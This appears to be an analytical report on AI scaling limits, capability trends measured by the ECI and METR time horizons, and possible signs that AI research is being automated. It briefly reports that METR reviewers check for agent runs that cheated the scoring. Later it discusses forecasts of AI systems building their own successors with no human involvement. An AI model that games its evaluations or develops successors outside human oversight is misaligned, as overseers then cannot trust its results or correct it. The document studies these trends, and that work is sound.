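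Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case is a weaker test than it looks, because lenders were relying largely on Broadcom and, for the buildings, on Google. An article by The Information about a panel discussion calls capital the primary bottleneck, ahead of compute, but the panellists were executives of companies that must raise money for data centres. Since Epoch AI wrote, lenders have also begun to charge some of these companies more for loans.

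Money becomes a harder limit once the top laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would then require total investment to more than double annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It does not predict a wall in 2029, because even flat spending would add chips for years.

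### How effort moved to RL and inference compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning models changed this balance because they could match the performance of models with roughly ten times as much pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, performance that had required $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now required $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

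OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But RL on a large model is slow and costly, because the model must work through a huge number of practice tasks. Developers also have to write those tasks and run many experiments to find settings that work. Anthropic was ahead in programming, so OpenAI was in a hurry and put its effort into a smaller model that became GPT-5.

Each kind of compute improves performance differently. Pre-training makes prediction better, RL makes lines of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely, and inference compute allows more steps of reasoning on each request. RL and inference compute complement each other, since a model without RL gains little from writing at length. In one early comparison, RL made it worthwhile for a model to reason for roughly 30 times as long, and the longer reasoning raised the score much more than RL did at a fixed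 length.

That comparison comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who considers it bad news. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but pays for inference every time someone uses it.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) relies mainly on a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

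Ord rounded up from the factor of about 4,000 that the readings imply. Readings from a later chart for OpenAI's o3 imply about 7,000. Either way, RL needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference to get the same improvement. From this, Ord derives a rule of thumb that ten times more RL compute helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

RL was nevertheless a bargain, because it started from almost nothing. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with pre-training compute fixed at 1.

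| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each row improves on the one before by the same amount, but the first improvement takes 9% more compute and the last takes more than nine times as much.

Suppose a laboratory can scale up RL compute tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites, while its total training compute grows fourfold a year. If RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months. Total compute use only doubles in that time, which is well within the laboratory's growth. After that, if the laboratory keeps RL and pre-training in proportion, RL can grow no faster than total compute. The next tenfold increase takes 20 months, so gains from RL arrive at a fifth of their earlier pace. A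 forecast that extended the trend from the first eight months would greatly overestimate later gains.

In practice, this took longer. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL training had matched its pre-training in size, and Ord thought the other leading laboratories were not far behind. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimated that RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. He therefore expected only a bit of slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

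Ord also doubts that RL can match the large jumps of the past. Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pre-training compute than the last. He estimates that a similar improvement would take 1,000 times more inference compute or 1,000,000 times more RL compute. To scale up RL that much for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace every chip in the data centre that trained it with five new data centres of the same size, then run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

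### Epoch AI's reply, and how the numbers come out

Epoch AI had already accepted part of this, writing in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) instead questions whether inference will stay expensive and whether RL scales as badly as claimed.

On the first point, the reply argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

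At these rates, a task that needs 30 times more inference compute falls back to its old cost in about 18 to 25 months. A full GPT-sized jump, using Ord's figure of 1,000-fold, would take three to four years to become as cheap as the older performance. Epoch AI is therefore right that users don't have to pay the high price for long, but a laboratory that wants the newest abilities still pays it, and pays again for the next jump. Epoch AI also warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would make costs seem to fall faster than they do.

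Bills can also rise for a harmless reason. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that models use more compute partly because they are completing larger tasks. If a task would take a person ten times as long and uses ten times as many tokens, the cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable inference scaling.

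The second point is harder to settle because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart and Ord had few data points. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale study in which one RL method improved more than twice as fast as another for each tenfold increase in compute. If the labs have doubled the slope that Ord measured, a GPT-sized jump would need 1,000 times more RL compute instead of 1,000,000. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would take about five years instead of ten.

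That is a large difference, but a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would take only 3.3 years at the same growth rate. Even with the better RL method, larger pre-training runs look attractive again once RL requires a lot of compute, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Larger pre-training runs would also require more text again.

*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum essay, points to signs that current RL methods mostly draw out abilities the model already has from pre-training. If so, better RL methods could draw out those abilities sooner without adding many new ones.

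*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum reply to Ord, considers how much progress would slow if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still triple effective compute every year, and better hardware would multiply it by another 1.4, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead, the same algorithmic gains would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. Progress in the slowdown would therefore be roughly half as fast, assuming that algorithms kept improving at the same rate with less new compute for experiments.

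Ord himself used similar language, saying scaling might become "maybe half as big a deal" as before. His forecast is for 2027 and later, so results from 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

### What better methods could ease

Automated AI research would help most with training text and RL tasks. AI systems can write both, and can look for methods that learn more from each document. The gains may be uneven, because RL works best where a program can check the answer, as Ord also stresses. Better methods can also lower the cost of inference, by training smaller models to imitate larger ones or by getting the same answer with fewer tokens.

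Automated researchers would do less to ease the limits on chips and power. They could design a better chip, but factories would still have to make it, and a gigawatt data centre would still take about two years to build. Research also uses much more compute than the final training run. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. More researchers, human or artificial, would have to share that compute for their experiments.

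Better models can increase investment by bringing in revenue and attracting lenders, but investment can't double every year for long unless the wider economy changes too.

An automated laboratory would thus gain mainly by finding compute multipliers, at least for the first year or two, because its chip supply would depend largely on orders and construction already under way. A recent case suggests that a laboratory can speed up without faster growth in training compute. The evaluator METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 and, Globaia reports, ruled out such growth as a cause of the company's faster progress.

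## Have measured capabilities slowed down or sped up?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on the two best-known measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, and has not clearly slowed on either since. Both measures exist because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too close to full marks to be distinguished. Comparing GPT-4 with a model from late 2026 therefore requires a measure that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark.

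### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI links using models tested on more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, while model B scores 60% on the new benchmark and was never tested on the old one. A's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so Epoch AI can place B on the same scale as models tested only on the old one. A long chain of such overlaps connects models that have no benchmark in common.

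Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the real scores. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should get 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit better should get 73%, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. The gains shrink even though the steps in ability are equal, so progress on a single test will appear to slow near the top even if ability is still rising at the same rate.

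Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no other natural meaning.

Saying that progress doubled from 8 ECI points a year to 16 assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at both ends of the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index will also rise faster than overall ability if people keep writing new tests for the skills that developers are training at the time.

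### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, which is an easier unit to understand. Its current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, with tools and a limit on tokens, and reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring. Finally it fits a curve to the results:

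chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The method works because the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, can complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single step.

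A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours. Success also varies a lot between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

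The human times are a weak point. The January version of METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. An error that grows with task length would make the slope wrong too. This could happen if stronger professionals did the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it.

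### The two trends

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until about April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The faster growth began before the press reported that OpenAI's Orion had disappointed the company's own staff, and it continued afterwards. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 since late 2024. These differences are too small, and the periods too dissimilar, to show a second acceleration.

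METR's horizons grow exponentially, so doubling time is the natural way to summarize their growth. When METR revised its test in January 2026, it published doubling times for both the old and new versions. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
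| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster over shorter periods. The two columns also differ, although they describe largely the same models. With the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. On the old tasks, the interval for growth since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days, so the speed-up could have been noise, but the interval on the new tasks excludes that figure. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but part of the measured acceleration came from changing the test.

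In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from more than 14 hours to about 12. This barely changes the trend, because 20% is a third of one doubling, or about a month of progress at the post-2024 rate, and horizons had doubled about eight times between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025.

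On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the newest results, from a wider set of METR tests. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024. If this second-hand figure is right, the faster pace has continued but has not increased.

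Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so steady growth in the ECI means exponential growth in task length. At 14 to 16 points a year, the time horizon doubles about three times a year, or once every four months.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is easy to find a bend in a noisy line by eye. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful public attempt to check whether the bend is real. It uses four measures:

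- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

The answer could depend on which models are included, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. A third recorded the best score available on each day, and the fourth also drew a straight line from each record to the next. Without those lines, developers who release models more often can appear to be making faster progress.

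Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each version. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a particular date. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to some point, predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a good way to choose between curves because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly.

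On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for models without written-out reasoning and one for reasoning models, rather than from a single straight line. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

The evidence that progress sped up is good, but the study doesn't establish what kind of speed-up it was. Two straight lines describe a single jump to a higher but steady rate. On each single measure, though, some curves that keep getting steeper forecast nearly as well as the two lines, and recursive self-improvement would look like one of those curves. A few years of data aren't enough to tell these patterns apart.

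On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the results best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight limits. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a break in the trend.

The three positive results are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI itself says that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

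METR's November tests give some support to that worry. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgment lags behind their programming, but showing that it is also improving more slowly would take several years of scores on the same tasks.

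OpenAI has since published a measure of pre-training alone, a chart of its models' perplexity, which is another form of the pre-training loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI used little text for the measurement, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact. But if the chart is roughly right, the people who said in 2024 that pre-training had plateaued were right about OpenAI, and the gains during those years, when the ECI sped up, came from the training that followed pre-training.

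### 50% and 80% success

METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which is closer to the reliability most employers would want from an assistant. These horizons are much shorter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and only one hour at 80%, using figures that appear to predate METR's correction.

The gap is so wide because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Putting Todd's two figures into METR's formula gives a β of about 0.53, which fixes the rest of the curve:

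| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 196 hours |
| 50% | 14 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 8 seconds |

The figures in the top and bottom rows are unreliable. According to Todd, the longest task in METR's test is about 30 hours, so 196 hours is an extrapolation. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

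The 80% horizon is also less independent of the 50% horizon than critics tend to assume, because both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers, h and β. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model does just as well on short tasks as before.

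METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that continues, requiring 80% success instead of 50% mostly delays each milestone. The 50% horizon is 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is a little under four doublings. At one doubling every four months, models would reach a given task length at 80% about 15 months after reaching it at 50%.

Naam bases his case on the length of real research tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he calculates that this length is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

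The level of these figures is a serious problem for using benchmark horizons to describe office work. Part of the gap, as Naam acknowledges, arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates concern researchers doing their own jobs. An expert may be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer. The rest of the gap is presumably due to the messiness of real work.

His conclusion about growth is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two rates gives a rough time horizon. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon grows only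 from about 13 minutes to 16.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

Two points per month are very little evidence, and the 80% row is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data. OpenAI's staff may also have changed what they asked agents to do. Still, the same results can show rapid growth or near stagnation, depending on the success rate. Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A rate of 50% may be good enough when a researcher can quickly see that an experiment has failed and restart it, but even 80% may be too low when mistakes are hard to spot.

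### Tests that run out

Models reached the ceiling of METR's best-known test in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the January version nearly saturated. A model's 50% horizon is the task length beyond which it fails more often than it succeeds, so METR can't locate it without enough tasks that the model fails. The essay *How to game the METR plot* had made a related criticism of the older version, which had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered, so one or two more successes there could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

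METR now warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the January test. In May it listed Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours". In June it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said its figures were not robust. For much of 2026, then, METR's chart could not have shown whether progress among the most capable models was speeding up or slowing down.

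Writing harder tests helps only for a while. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about 0.5% at first. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September and also 99.9% the same day.

The two September scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and manages what it can remember. The lower score, 62.7%, comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. Only the 62.7% should be compared with the earlier scores. The gap between the two shows how much of a measured ability can depend on the software around the model, but it isn't progress over time.

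FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, took a little longer to saturate. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored about 98% on 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the set in June. Wrong answer keys lower every model's score, so some of the rise may come from the repairs, but they can't explain most of it.

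These cases are poor evidence about the speed of progress in general. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, they change fastest in the middle, so a test can go from almost nothing to almost full marks while ability rises at a constant rate. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only within a narrow range. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. The rapid rise in scores on hard tests shows that the best models passed through the range those tests covered. We would need an index with many overlapping tests to tell whether they did so faster than before.

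### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which set off a debate about whether a new acceleration had begun. Todd estimates that Mythos was about six months of normal progress ahead on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

Anthropic's own analysis shows that a single model can establish little about the trend. With the same data, the company estimated that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times as fast) if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times) if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

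Todd thought a fluke, or a lagging company catching up, was among the likelier explanations. Mythos scored about 161 on the public ECI by outside estimates. GPT-5 scored 150, and eight months of progress at 14 to 16 points a year would bring that to 159 to 161, so Mythos was on trend for the industry. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures. Todd thinks even 161 is slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mythos can therefore be a large jump over Anthropic's earlier models and still an ordinary step for the field.

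The choice of tests may have added to the jump. Anthropic's AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private and only loosely linked to Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that AECI gives more weight to programming and long tasks, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. If so, an improvement concentrated in programming would look bigger on AECI than on the public index.

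The other explanation Todd favoured is that Mythos was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and a developer can't make such a leap every two months. Claude Opus 4.7, from the cheaper line, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on the old trend, as one would expect if size was responsible. Anthropic credited research by its human staff and kept the details secret. That doesn't rule out a larger model, since better methods and more compute often arrive together.

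Todd also predicted that if Mythos was as far ahead as AECI implied, METR would find a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and about six hours at 80%. METR could not measure a horizon as long as 40 hours, but the chart that Naam reproduces puts the 80% horizon at about four hours. That is less than Todd expected, but it is still about two doublings from the one hour that Opus 4.6 reached two months earlier. The trend since 2023 implied about half a doubling in that time. Opus 4.6 had been on or slightly below trend at 80%, which accounts for a little of the difference, but the jump was real, at least on long programming tasks.

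Distinguishing a jump from a new trend requires scores from later models. In the public data, the ECI kept rising at about its old rate into September, and METR's doubling time in November was no shorter than before Mythos. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of scores on Anthropic's own scale, the AECI, and found a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone can still explain the public models but not the unreleased ones.

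## What signs would show that AI research is being automated?

Capability scores alone can't show why progress sped up. A laboratory that buys more chips, trains a larger model or hires better researchers can produce the same jump in scores as one whose AI systems have taken over the research. People inside the laboratories have said what they expect to happen, and several groups have proposed other signs to watch for.

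### What the laboratories expect

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three possible futures:

- The trend stalls, because scaling stops paying off, research judgment doesn't improve with more compute and data, or chips and electricity run short.
- AI systems do most of the development work, while people choose the directions and judge the results.
- AI systems design and train their own successors, at a pace that depends on how much compute they have and how quickly they find more efficient methods.

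Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. It thinks the evidence points to heavy automation under human direction.

This expectation assumes that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says its model Claude already excels at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, each researcher could steer far more work than before. Human review is already a limit at Anthropic, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

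Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He gave this estimate in *Automating AI Research*, a spring 2026 issue of his newsletter, and based it mostly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where AI systems must rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the results, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench is closer to real model development because AI systems must train small open models further. The best systems scored 25–28% on it, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had made.

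Clark concluded that AI can automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research and did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas. He did not expect a model to train its successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it might happen within a year or two. The first case would probably involve a small model, since the leading models cost far more and take many people's hard work.

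In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an intern-level system. It defines this as one that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

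These statements deserve some skepticism because the companies raise money on the promise of such systems, and a company with a public deadline has a motive to conclude that it met the deadline. Clark's forecast and Anthropic's essay are also not independent, since he contributed to both.

### What 25 researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets better at programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects without people.

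The researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Those at companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

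The interviews can't distinguish between two plausible explanations for the split. Company researchers may know more, because they have watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, sometimes before outsiders could. But some of them also said that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies, which would fill the companies with believers even if nobody learned anything by working there.

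The sample also leans towards people who had already thought about the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, finding some by searching for terms such as "recursive self-improvement". They recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One person devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, so the counts are rough.

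When asked what would change their minds, the researchers most often named programming ability, which came up in eight interviews. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. Five people wanted a single clear demonstration, even if the system couldn't repeat it reliably. One suggested an AI system that trains a model with 7 billion parameters with almost no help. A PhD student proposed a harder test: AI inventing a new kind of post-training and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

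One company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought might take another five doublings. He assumed four months per doubling, which put it in the spring of 2027. If the second-hand account of METR's November results is right, GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours several months early. That hasn't settled whether AI research is being automated, because a time horizon describes what a model can do in a test. A laboratory may not be using the model that way, or may gain little when it does.

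### What makes a sign informative

A sign is evidence of automation only if it is likelier when AI is doing the research than when progress is ordinary. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio between those two chances:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with automation / chance of the sign without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is initially 20% confident that a laboratory has automated its research, which is odds of 1 to 4. A sign that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the laboratory has automated its research as if it hasn't would raise the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A sign that is 6 times as likely would raise them to 6 to 4, or 60%.

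If the sign fails to appear, how much the estimate changes depends on the two chances themselves as well as their ratio. The next table also uses invented numbers and keeps the starting point of 20%.

| | Chance with automation | Chance without it | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Rare sign | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

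The common sign is very weak evidence of automation, because it would probably have appeared without automation. But its absence is stronger evidence against automation than the absence of the rare sign, because an automated laboratory would almost always show the common one.

Several weak signs can add up. If the probability that AI research is being automated starts at 20%, two independent signs that are each 1.5 times as likely under automation would raise it to 36%, and five would raise it to about 65%. But independence is a hard condition to meet. For example, a large delivery of new chips could help a laboratory find more efficient methods, release models more often and keep its service running at busy times. Anyone who counted those three signs separately, despite their shared cause, would be far too confident that research was being automated.

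The same test applies to announcements. If a company would probably have declared its research intern a success whether or not research had changed much, the declaration should hardly change anyone's view. The measurements behind it could still be informative, especially if outsiders can check them.

People can also keep disagreeing despite good evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants expected rapid progress to extremely capable systems, while others expected a plateau short of human ability in at least some important areas. Each group could explain away any evidence that seemed to contradict its view.

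When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could call this a bottleneck, and people who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress could see the start of a feedback loop. Those who expected slow progress could reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so AI would soon run out of them. If both sides considered an observation equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation gives neither a reason to change its view. To test their views, they would have to find something on which their predictions differ and write those predictions down beforehand.

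### How automation would produce each sign

**Sudden efficiency gains** are the sign most clearly linked to research. If AI agents write and run experiments, a laboratory can test more ideas each month. It should then be quicker to find compute multipliers, which reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect large and sustained gains in compute efficiency if AI speeds up improvements in algorithms and data.

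Faster programming does little to speed up research if every experiment must wait for the same chips. Efficiency can also rise for reasons other than automation, such as better data or more compute. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. A laboratory could therefore measure a large gain from scaling up, without any new idea from a human or an AI. One large gain is also weak evidence of automation, because human researchers have made such discoveries before, including the Chinchilla recipe. A series of large gains without matching growth in compute or staff would be much stronger evidence.

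**Frequent releases** could follow if agents shorten the training and testing between versions. This sign can miss progress, though, because a company can finish a model without releasing it. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. Their detailed breakdown is less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government.

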